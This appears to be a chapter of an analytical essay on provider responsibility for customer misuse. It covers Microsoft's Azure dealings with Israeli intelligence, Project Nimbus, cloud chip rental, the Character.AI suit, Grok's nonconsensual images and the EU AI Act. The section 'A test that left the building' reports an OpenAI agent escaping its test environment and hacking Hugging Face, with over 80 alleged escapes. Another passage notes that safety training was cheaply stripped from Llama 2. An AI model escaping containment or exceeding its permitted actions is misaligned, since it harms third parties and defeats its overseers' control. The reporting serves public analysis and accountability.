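On 6 August 2025 the Guardian and two Israeli outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli army's signals intelligence unit, was storing recordings of millions of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud platform. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* draws on interviews with 11 Microsoft and Israeli intelligence sources and leaked Microsoft documents.

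By this account, the unit's commander, Yossi Sariel, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in late 2021 and won support for a customised, segregated area within Azure. Until then the unit's own servers had held the calls of tens of thousands of people it considered suspects, whereas Azure had room for everyone's calls. Three intelligence sources said the unit had used the recordings to plan airstrikes in Gaza. Several also insisted that the project had saved Israeli lives by exposing planned attacks.

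According to the leaked documents, Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data in July 2025. The reporters converted this to 200 million hours of audio, which assumes about 58 megabytes an hour and that all the data was audio, although dozens of army units bought cloud services from Microsoft. Ynetnews' *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report says* gives a figure of up to 8,000 terabytes for the surveillance project.

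Microsoft replied that Nadella had attended the meeting for ten minutes, that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity, and that it had never known about the surveillance of civilians. The Israeli military went further and denied that Microsoft had worked with it on storing or processing data. That is hard to believe, because Microsoft had already said publicly that it sold Azure services to Israel's defence ministry.

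### Two reviews with different answers

Microsoft made that admission in a May 2025 statement, after the Associated Press had reported on the army's use of Azure. Microsoft (2025) said that it had interviewed dozens of employees, assessed documents and hired an outside firm. It said it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza or that the ministry had broken its terms of service. It did not publish the review. It also said that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds.

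Nine days after the Guardian's report, Microsoft opened a second review, led by the law firm Covington & Burling. On 25 September Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told employees that the company had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit within the defence ministry. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith (2025) explained that the reviewers had read Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents and messages, but none of the ministry's content. They found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's report, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands. Smith thanked the newspaper, whose sources had information that Microsoft "could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments".

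Privacy explains less than Smith implies, because the second review also left the customer's files closed and still found evidence. The promise not to open them therefore cannot be why the first review found none. The second review probably found evidence because the reviewers knew from the Guardian's allegations what to look for. The May review had mostly examined whether Microsoft's technology had harmed people in Gaza, which is hard to tell from billing records. But those records can show that an intelligence unit is storing a great deal of data in the Netherlands, which is a good reason to ask the customer what the data is.

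Some Microsoft employees may not have needed to ask. One intelligence source told +972 Magazine that executives at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary knew the unit had run out of space for audio files, and that "you don't have to be a genius to figure it out". This is one anonymous source's opinion. But The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026) summarises a report by the Israeli newspaper Globes that Microsoft later investigated whether the subsidiary had been open enough with headquarters about the ministry's use of its systems. It is similarly hard to establish what Nike's headquarters knew about its leaked audit, since nobody outside the company knows who read it there.

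### Employees and investors

Microsoft employees in a group called No Azure for Apartheid had been protesting over the Israeli contracts for more than a year. The company fired two people who interrupted its fiftieth-anniversary celebration in April 2025 and another who interrupted a speech by Nadella in May. In July 60 investors with $80 million in shares asked it to review how it dealt with customers who misused AI. According to Michigan Public's *Protesters occupy Microsoft office as company reviews its work with Israel's military* (2025), police arrested 18 people at a protest at the headquarters in late August; a week later they arrested seven who had occupied Smith's office. Microsoft fired four more employees that week, according to The National's *Microsoft fires four workers after protests against its ties to Israel* (2025).

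Microsoft announced the second review on 15 August, before the arrests, so the occupation did not cause it. The earlier protests probably helped to prompt the May review, because Microsoft said then that it was responding to concerns from employees and the public. The newspaper investigation is the best-supported cause of the cut-off, though Microsoft might have answered the Guardian with another denial if its staff had been quiet. The reporters also relied on insiders, as Nike's critics did when the Ernst & Young audit leaked.

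### Where the data went

The unit had seven weeks between the newspaper report and the cut-off. That was plenty of time to copy the data, since a 100-gigabit-per-second connection can copy 8,000 terabytes in about a week. Sources told the Guardian that the unit moved the data out of the Netherlands soon after publication and planned to transfer it to Amazon Web Services. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military answered Ynetnews' requests for comment. Microsoft's final summary also mentions reports that the ministry planned to use a competing platform.

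If those reports are right, the cut-off changed who held the recordings but did little for the people recorded. Suspending the service on 6 August might have kept the data in place, but Microsoft would have been acting on an unchecked allegation against a customer that may also have been using the service lawfully.

SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the protest group called the decision unprecedented but said it covered only one unit and a small part of the services. Human Rights Watch's *Palestine* (2025) describes an October 2025 letter in which several rights groups asked Microsoft to suspend any other business that contributed to abuses.

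In May 2026 the head of Microsoft Israel, Alon Haimovich, left after the internal investigation, and Microsoft France took over management of the subsidiary. In June the company published Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, which reported no new findings, did not mention the departures and confirmed that the ministry was still a customer. Microsoft promised to:

- improve its checks before signing national security contracts;
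- review how it handles employees' security clearances outside the United States;
- revisit its policies when circumstances change, for instance when a conflict begins;
- give employees clearer guidance on acceptable use;
- let employees report concerns about the use of its technology anonymously.

These are promises about process, like several of Knight's in 1998, and outsiders cannot check most of them. The last one could matter most, because Microsoft learned so much from people outside the normal channels. According to the summary, Microsoft gave the ministry a chance to show that its use of the disabled services complied with the terms. A provider that cannot look inside an account can still ask the customer to explain how it is used, and treat a poor answer as a reason to stop providing the service.

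On 7 December 2026 two campaign groups asked the Dutch data protection authority to investigate Microsoft over Al Munasseq, an app through which Palestinians must apply for Israeli permits to work, travel for medical care or visit family. According to Anadolu's *Rights groups accuse Microsoft of facilitating Israeli ‘apartheid’ via military permit app*, the groups argue that Dutch servers handle the app's monitoring and authentication, based on a whistleblower's records that Amnesty International's Security Lab reviewed. The regulator has yet to rule. The same day a coalition of legal groups sent Microsoft a second warning about its remaining contracts, according to Tech Justice Law's *Microsoft’s Continued Provision of Products and Services* (2026).

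### A contract without an exit

Google and Amazon had much less freedom to do what Microsoft did, if leaked documents from Israel's Finance Ministry are accurate. In 2021 the two companies signed a $1.2 billion contract, Project Nimbus, to supply the Israeli government with cloud and AI services for at least seven years. The Wire's *No restrictions and a secret wink*, which republishes an investigation by the same three outlets, reports that the contract forbids them to suspend or restrict Israel's use of their services, even if it breaks their own terms. Breaking this clause would bring a lawsuit and heavy penalties. Israel may use any service as long as it obeys Israeli law, respects copyright and does not resell the technology.

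Under a second clause, if a foreign court orders one of the companies to hand over Israeli data and forbids it to tell the customer, the company must send Israel a payment that encodes the dialling code of the court's country. An American order would require 1,000 shekels and an Italian one 3,900.

Google said its terms of service and acceptable use policy govern the contract, but would not say which Israeli demands it had accepted. Amazon said it had no visibility into what its customers ran. Both denied evading their legal obligations, and Israel's Finance Ministry called it baseless to suggest that Israel made companies break the law. The Jerusalem Post bases its account of the contract terms on the Guardian's reporting, so it does not confirm them independently. The digital rights group EFF says it has received no substantive answer from either company about their human rights commitments.

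A company that has signed such a clause cannot later use its lack of control as an excuse, because it gave up that control to win business. The two companies' willingness to accept the terms reportedly helped them beat Microsoft to the contract. Microsoft kept its right to suspend service and used it once, and the defence ministry has since moved much of its cloud work to Amazon and Google. Globes reports that the ministry wants to renew its Microsoft contract at the end of 2026 on a smaller scale. A provider acting alone therefore loses business by keeping its power to refuse service, which is an argument for a law that stops any provider from signing that power away.

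In 2022 Israel's Justice Ministry warned that French and German rules on corporate due diligence could lead courts to restrict services to Israel, according to +972 Magazine. The European directive would do less than the ministry feared, since it sets no downstream duties for services.

### Foreign customers who rent chips

American officials worry about a different customer, a Chinese laboratory that trains a model on rented chips. Export law requires a licence to ship an advanced chip to China, but using a chip in Virginia or Malaysia remotely from Shanghai does not count as exporting it to China, so a provider can generally rent it out without a licence. The Commerce Department warned in May 2025 that a provider may still need one if it knows that the customer is training a model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

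In January 2024 the department proposed a rule under which American cloud providers would have to:

1. collect and verify the identity of foreign customers, including who really owns the account;
2. make their foreign resellers do the same;
3. report any foreign customer whose work could produce a large AI model useful for cyberattacks.

President Biden's 2023 order on AI provisionally set the threshold for such a model at 10^26 arithmetic operations, on a cluster above a certain size. A provider can recognise training on that scale without reading the customer's files. If each chip performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the training would take about 70 million chip-hours, or about three months on 30,000 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, it would cost around $140 million. A customer could avoid detection by training a smaller model or by splitting the work among several providers, which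 is one reason to send the reports to a single government office.

The proposal lost much of its legal basis in January 2025, when President Trump revoked Biden's order before the department had finalized the rule. Trump's January 2021 order, which called for identity checks on foreign customers, did not cover reports on AI training.

Congress has tried to close the gap. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would let the Commerce Department control remote access to chips as it controls their shipment. The gap was still open in June 2026, when Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced the Cloud Security Act in the House. IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) reports that their bill would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the department. That would help providers that want to report misuse but fear breaking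 their promises to customers, but it would do nothing about providers that prefer not to know about it. Neither bill was among the three export-control measures that the press listed in the House's defence package in December 2026.

### More control than Nike, less sight

Microsoft had more control over Azure than Nike had over any factory. Nike could threaten a contractor, inspect it or leave, and when it left Saga Sports the stitchers lost their work. Microsoft disabled particular services for one unit and kept the rest of the contract running, including its cybersecurity work. In the weeks after the Hamas attack of October 2023, it had also judged Israel's requests for emergency help in finding hostages one at a time, approving some and refusing others.

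Nike was better placed than Microsoft to find out about abuses. Its staff could walk around a shoe plant, and its contractors had agreed to show their records. Microsoft had promised not to look at its customers' files, and that promise protects hospitals and journalists as well as armies. Having providers read everything to catch a few abusive customers would do more harm than good. But a provider could require a small number of customers, such as intelligence agencies, to explain each large project as a condition of service. Microsoft's engineers were reportedly in daily contact with Unit 8200 in 2022, so asking would not have been difficult.

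Microsoft expected the partnership to bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years, according to the leaked documents. Even $900 million would have come to $180 million a year, less than 0.1% of its revenue of about $280 billion in its 2025 financial year, so it could afford stricter checks.

The case shows that a large provider can cut off part of a military customer's service, and that its own business records can be enough to justify this. It is much weaker evidence about what happened to Palestinians, because nobody outside the army has examined the recordings, and the claim that they guided airstrikes rests on anonymous sources. It also can't show how often cloud customers do similar things. Reporters found this customer because insiders leaked documents, and a provider whose employees stay quiet would look blameless from outside.

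Whether a provider's refusal works depends on the other providers. Microsoft's withdrawal probably caused the unit some expense and trouble, but the data was reportedly bound for a company that, according to the Nimbus documents, had agreed never to withdraw. Refusal is somewhat more likely to work against a laboratory renting chips to train a large model, because few companies can supply 30,000 advanced chips at once, and a single licensing rule could bind all the American ones.

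## AI models: case reports on developers, deployers and users

A developer can keep an AI model on servers it controls, as a cloud company keeps its computers, or hand the model over, as a chip maker hands over a chip. The customer defence is therefore much more plausible for some models than for others, even among models from the same company.

### Three ways to release a model

Many developers run their own app, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. Every conversation passes through the developer's servers, usually under a user's account. The developer can screen requests automatically, close accounts and change the model's behaviour overnight. But its staff cannot read everything, and each message in a harmful project may look innocent on its own.

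Developers also sell access to their models through an interface. A business's software sends text to the model and gets a reply, and the business pays by the amount of text. The developer knows the business and can see its requests, but often does not know who the business's users are or what happens to the reply. A request to summarise a medical record might come from a hospital or from an insurer looking for reasons to refuse a claim. When a cloud company resells the model, as Microsoft did to ByteDance, the developer may see even less.

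A model developer can still cut a business off, which is a serious threat. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* that software built around one model's quirks can be costly to move to another.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it without an account. The developer cannot see, change or stop the copies other people run. It can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it.

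Most developers also have a usage policy, which lists what customers may not do. A developer can enforce the policy on an app or an interface by closing accounts. For open weights it has only a licence, and it must find the offender before it can sue. Meta's licence for its Llama models banned military use, but Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese army had built a military intelligence tool from one of them. Meta called this unauthorised but could do little more.

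A usage policy can therefore help a developer deny responsibility for a harm that the policy did nothing to prevent. Like Nike's code of conduct, it is only about as useful as the checks behind it. Engineers who made general tools told Widder and Nafus that their work was neutral, but a company that has listed forbidden uses has clearly thought about who might misuse its product.

### Google and the chatbot it did not sell

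In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. He had become attached to chatbots that play fictional characters on Character.AI, an app made by Character Technologies. Google had neither made nor sold the app.

According to her complaint, the founders had built an earlier chatbot, LaMDA, at Google. Google refused to release it in 2021, citing its safety policies, and the founders left to start their own company. From 2023 Google supplied the company with computing in return for a convertible note. In August 2024 Google agreed to a $2.7 billion deal to license the company's model and rehired both founders.

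In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Google asked the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida to dismiss the claims against it, arguing that it was only an investor and a service provider. Judge Anne Conway took the facts alleged in the complaint as true and let two claims against Google go ahead.

One claim treated Google as the maker of a component. Under the Florida law that Conway applied, such a company answers for harm from the finished product in two situations:

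- The component was itself defective and caused the harm.
- The company took a substantial part in building the component into the product, and this made the product defective and caused the harm.

Conway relied on the second. She held that Google would not be a supplier if Character Technologies had merely used technology similar to what Google had published. But Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design, and that the app could not have existed without Google's chips and cloud services. The alleged defect was that the chatbots seemed human, which led Sewell to read too much into their words, a danger Google employees had warned about.

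The other claim was that Google had aided Character Technologies' wrongdoing. This claim requires actual knowledge, so ignoring warning signs is not enough. Conway thought Google's internal research on LaMDA made it plausible that Google knew the app was defective. She also distinguished Google's help from Twitter's service to the Islamic State, because Twitter had given the group the same service as anyone else, while Google offered its cloud services only to sophisticated customers and had adapted them to Character Technologies' needs.

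The reasoning about knowledge is weaker, because a warning about one model in 2021 does not show what Google knew about another company's app two years later. Goldman notes in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that the court could not yet consider what either company had done to fix the problem.

Goldman also feared that developers who let others build on their models could become strictly liable for the resulting products, and would respond by offering only their own products. The ruling is narrower, because it depends on Google's alleged part in building the app, and a developer that sells the same interface to thousands of businesses does not help build their apps. But a supplier of a defective component can be liable without helping to build the final product, and the ruling does not settle when a model counts as defective.

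Google said it "did not create, design, or manage" the app or any part of it, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. No jury heard evidence on this. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle, and the court dismissed the case. It gave them 90 days to complete the agreement or reopen the case for good cause (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they also agreed in principle to settle similar suits. Like the false advertising case against Nike, *Garcia* shows that such a claim can survive a motion to dismiss, but it leaves the facts unresolved.

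### Grok and the people who prompted it

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs, including children, and it did. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) states that Grok generated at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that figure from a sample of Grok's images, so "at least" is too strong.

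X defended itself by placing responsibility on users. It warned through its safety account that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded such content (Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026)).

The users chose to do wrong and punishing them is reasonable, but the rest of the defence fails. Elon Musk's company xAI developed Grok and owned X, so no other firm stood between the developer and the user. Grok posted many of the images publicly on X, where the company could see them. X could also limit the feature, since in January it restricted image generation to paying users and then announced a block on edits that undressed real people. Tech Policy Press' *EU lawmakers move to ban AI nudifiers but enforcement remains unclear* later reported that Grok was still generating sexualised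 deepfakes of famous women, so the block was evidently incomplete.

Regulators focused on the company. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation that could lead to a fine of £18 million or 10% of X's worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Ofcom (2026) was still publishing updates in October. The European Commission opened an investigation in January under the Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create.

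The EU then added a ban to its AI Act, through an amendment otherwise meant to simplify the Act (European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026)). The ban took effect on 2 December 2026 and covers sexual images of people who have not consented and child sexual abuse material. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026), it forbids companies to sell a system that is designed to make such images or that lacks reasonable safety measures to prevent them. It also forbids using a system to make them, but the user's guilt no longer excuses a seller who took no precautions.

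Much will depend on what counts as "reasonable". Markéta Gregorová, a member of the European Parliament who worked on the amendment, told Tech Policy Press that most providers already had such measures, so complying would cost them little. This makes it hard for a company to argue that prevention is impractical. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needs new rules, and sees the Commission's investigation as a test of whether it can enforce the rules it already had.

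Hopkins and colleagues distinguish four responses to harm, which help to show what the ban can achieve. *Recourse* stops the harm, *repair* corrects it, *reparation* compensates for it, and *prevention* acts before it happens. X could provide recourse by switching the feature off, but the harm was largely impossible to repair because people could have copied the images anywhere. Garcia could receive only reparation. When a harm is this hard to undo, a rule that takes effect before the sale is worth more to potential victims than a right to sue afterwards.

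### A test that left the building

A developer cannot blame customers for what its model does before any customer has it. In July 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment that should have been isolated and broken into the servers of another AI company, Hugging Face, using stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability. According to KQED, the testers had told the models to hack, but not to leave the test environment or attack another company. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI traced it to its own tests, so the victim had to provide its own recourse, in the terms that Hopkins and colleagues use.

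California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about safety and of creating a public nuisance by developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards. He wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the risky practices. He also alleges that OpenAI's agents escaped containment more than 80 times (Katz, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*).

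OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has since published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. The fact that the problem is common is a good reason for a rule covering all the laboratories, but it is little evidence of whether OpenAI ran this test carefully.

OpenAI might instead argue that nobody could have predicted what the agent did. The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment (Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, explain that negligence law requires a company to foresee only the kind of harm, not exactly how it will happen. They also cite a Canadian tribunal that in 2024 rejected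 Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. A worker can at least sue a contractor, which is a separate company, but a model has no money and no legal existence.

The case is at an early stage, and the claims remain allegations. The state says OpenAI has answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If the case continues, the court can order OpenAI to produce its internal records. Nike's critics saw Nike's internal records only when somebody leaked them.

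### A supplier that wanted a say

In its dispute with the US defence department, Anthropic claimed a say over how the department used its product, and the department rejected that claim. This reversed the usual positions of supplier and customer.

In July 2025 Anthropic won a contract worth up to $200 million with the US Department of Defense, and its Claude models ran on classified military networks. The company's terms ruled out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement. Early in 2026 the department demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. It said it had no interest in either forbidden use, but that a contractor should not set limits on the military.

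Anthropic refused in late February. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, which also threatened its business with other military contractors. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures, finding that they looked like retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate supply-chain order while it considered the case.

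The department's concerns were reasonable. Voters can remove a government that misuses its weapons but not Anthropic's board, and a commander needs to know that software will keep working. But the department could deal with both concerns by buying from another supplier, as it did. Penalising Anthropic goes further, because other suppliers will learn that setting limits is dangerous.

Anthropic said in court that it could not alter Claude or switch it off once it was running on the military's classified systems. If so, Anthropic relied on the military to keep its word about the limits on Claude's use, much as the developer of an open-weight model relies on users to follow its licence. This makes the fear that Anthropic would sabotage an operation less convincing, but it also explains why the contract's wording mattered so much to the company.

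Setting limits can also make it harder for a supplier to disclaim the uses it allows. By forbidding two uses, Anthropic showed that it had thought about what the military might do with Claude. A customer that insists on deciding every use takes on more of the responsibility, but that does not excuse a supplier that gave up its say to win the contract, as Google and Amazon reportedly did in Project Nimbus.

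### What developers owe other companies under the EU AI Act

The AI Act divides duties among the companies in a chain before anything goes wrong. Reed and colleagues complain that its vocabulary differs from the usual one. The Act calls whoever develops a model or system and puts it on the market a "provider", and the organisation that uses it a "deployer". A firm that builds a recruitment tool on someone else's model is therefore the provider of the tool, and the employer that screens applicants with it is the deployer.

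Since 2 August 2025, providers of new general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, have had to:

- keep technical documentation and give it to the authorities on request;
- give firms that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits and to meet their own duties;
- have a policy for complying with copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content used in training.

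Providers of the most powerful models must also test them for serious risks, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The duty to inform downstream firms addresses the gap that Widder and Nafus found between software modules, but it does less to get information back upstream. A deployer of a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, will have to report serious incidents to the system's provider. However, the EU has postponed the high-risk rules until at least December 2027.

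The Commission could not fine model providers during the first year, but it gained that power on 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) also reports that, from the same date, chatbots must tell people they are dealing with AI and deepfakes must carry labels.

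The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 suggest that a firm becomes a provider itself if it modifies someone else's model using more than a third of the computing that trained the original. Its duties then cover only the modification. Few firms will come close to this threshold. If the original took 3 × 10^24 operations to train, the threshold is 10^24. A firm that adapts the model for a day on eight chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, uses about 2.8 × 10^20, or about 1/3,600 of the threshold.

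This spares small firms a lot of paperwork, but the amount of computing used is a poor measure of how dangerous a change to a model is. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues removed most of the safety training from one of Meta's Llama 2 chat models for less than $200. Someone who did the same to a model today would fall far below the threshold and have no obligations under the rules for general-purpose models, although the change could matter more than months of ordinary training.

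### Whether to spare open-weight developers

The AI Act exempts some open-weight developers from preparing documentation and informing downstream firms. They must still follow the copyright rules and publish the training summary. The exemption does not cover the most powerful models, or models whose licence restricts commercial use.

One argument for sparing developers of open-weight models from liability is that they cannot see or stop what others do with the model after release. Open weights also have benefits that a strict rule could destroy. A hospital can run the model without sending patients' records to anyone, researchers can examine it, and no supplier can withdraw it. A developer that earns nothing from its users has no income from them to pay for their misconduct, so liability might end free releases.

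The reply is that the developer chose to give up control. Before publishing, it could have tested the model, tried to strip out the safeguards as Lermen and colleagues did, or offered the model through an interface for a few months to see how people used it. This objection also applies to the Nimbus contract, but it is stronger here because nobody can reverse the release.

Suppose there is a 5% chance that somebody will find a dangerous use for a model after its release. If the model is behind an interface, the developer can shut off access within days and the harm is 10 units. If its weights are open, copies stay in circulation and the harm is 100. The expected harm is then 0.5 for the model behind an interface and 5 for the open one, so openness has to bring at least 4.5 units of extra benefit. But if an equally capable open model is already available, the harm will probably happen anyway,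 and the new release adds almost nothing to it.

It makes sense to leave most open-weight developers alone and be strict with those whose models can do something dangerous that no open model could do before. The Act's rule for the most powerful models roughly follows this approach, but it is based on training computation, and a smaller model trained on specialised data could be more dangerous in one field.

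The ban on sexual images raises a harder problem. An open-weight image model may have reasonable safety measures when it is released, but someone else can then adapt the model and remove them. Regulators will have to decide whether a measure is reasonable if anyone can remove it at little expense.

### The four questions for each kind of release

The questions about knowledge, control, benefit and refusal have different answers for an app, an interface and open weights.

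| | The developer's own app | Paid access through an interface | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Knowledge** | Sees accounts and conversations | Sees the business and its requests, but often not the final user | Sees nothing after release, but can test beforehand |
| **Control** | Can change the model, filter requests and close accounts | Can cut off a business or set conditions, but relies on it to supervise its users | Ends at release |
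| **Benefit** | Earns subscriptions or advertising from users, including those who do harm | Earns more as use grows, harmful or not | Usually earns nothing from the user, but may gain reputation and business |
| **Refusal** | Stops one person, who may open another account or go to a rival | Costs the business time and money, because moving to another model takes work | Can refuse everyone, by not publishing, or no one |

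The customer defence is weakest for the developer's own app, where the developer sees the misuse and can stop it. When a business uses the model through an interface, the strength of the defence depends on how the developer and the business share the work. A developer that serves a children's app knows enough to require age checks, while the business is better placed to notice that one child is in distress. The defence is strongest for open weights after release, but it does not cover the decision to release them.

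Responsibility is harder to assign because some companies benefit from misuse more than others. An API provider that charges by volume earns money from a fraudster's requests until it catches the fraudster, so it has a financial reason to be slow. A publisher of open weights has less to gain from misuse, which counts in its favour, although Meta and others release models partly because wide adoption helps their business.

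If a company closes a fraudster's account, the fraudster can download an open model instead, so closing the account prevents little fraud unless the company's model is much better at the task. Publishing a more capable open model therefore weakens every other developer's usage policy, and those developers have no say in it.
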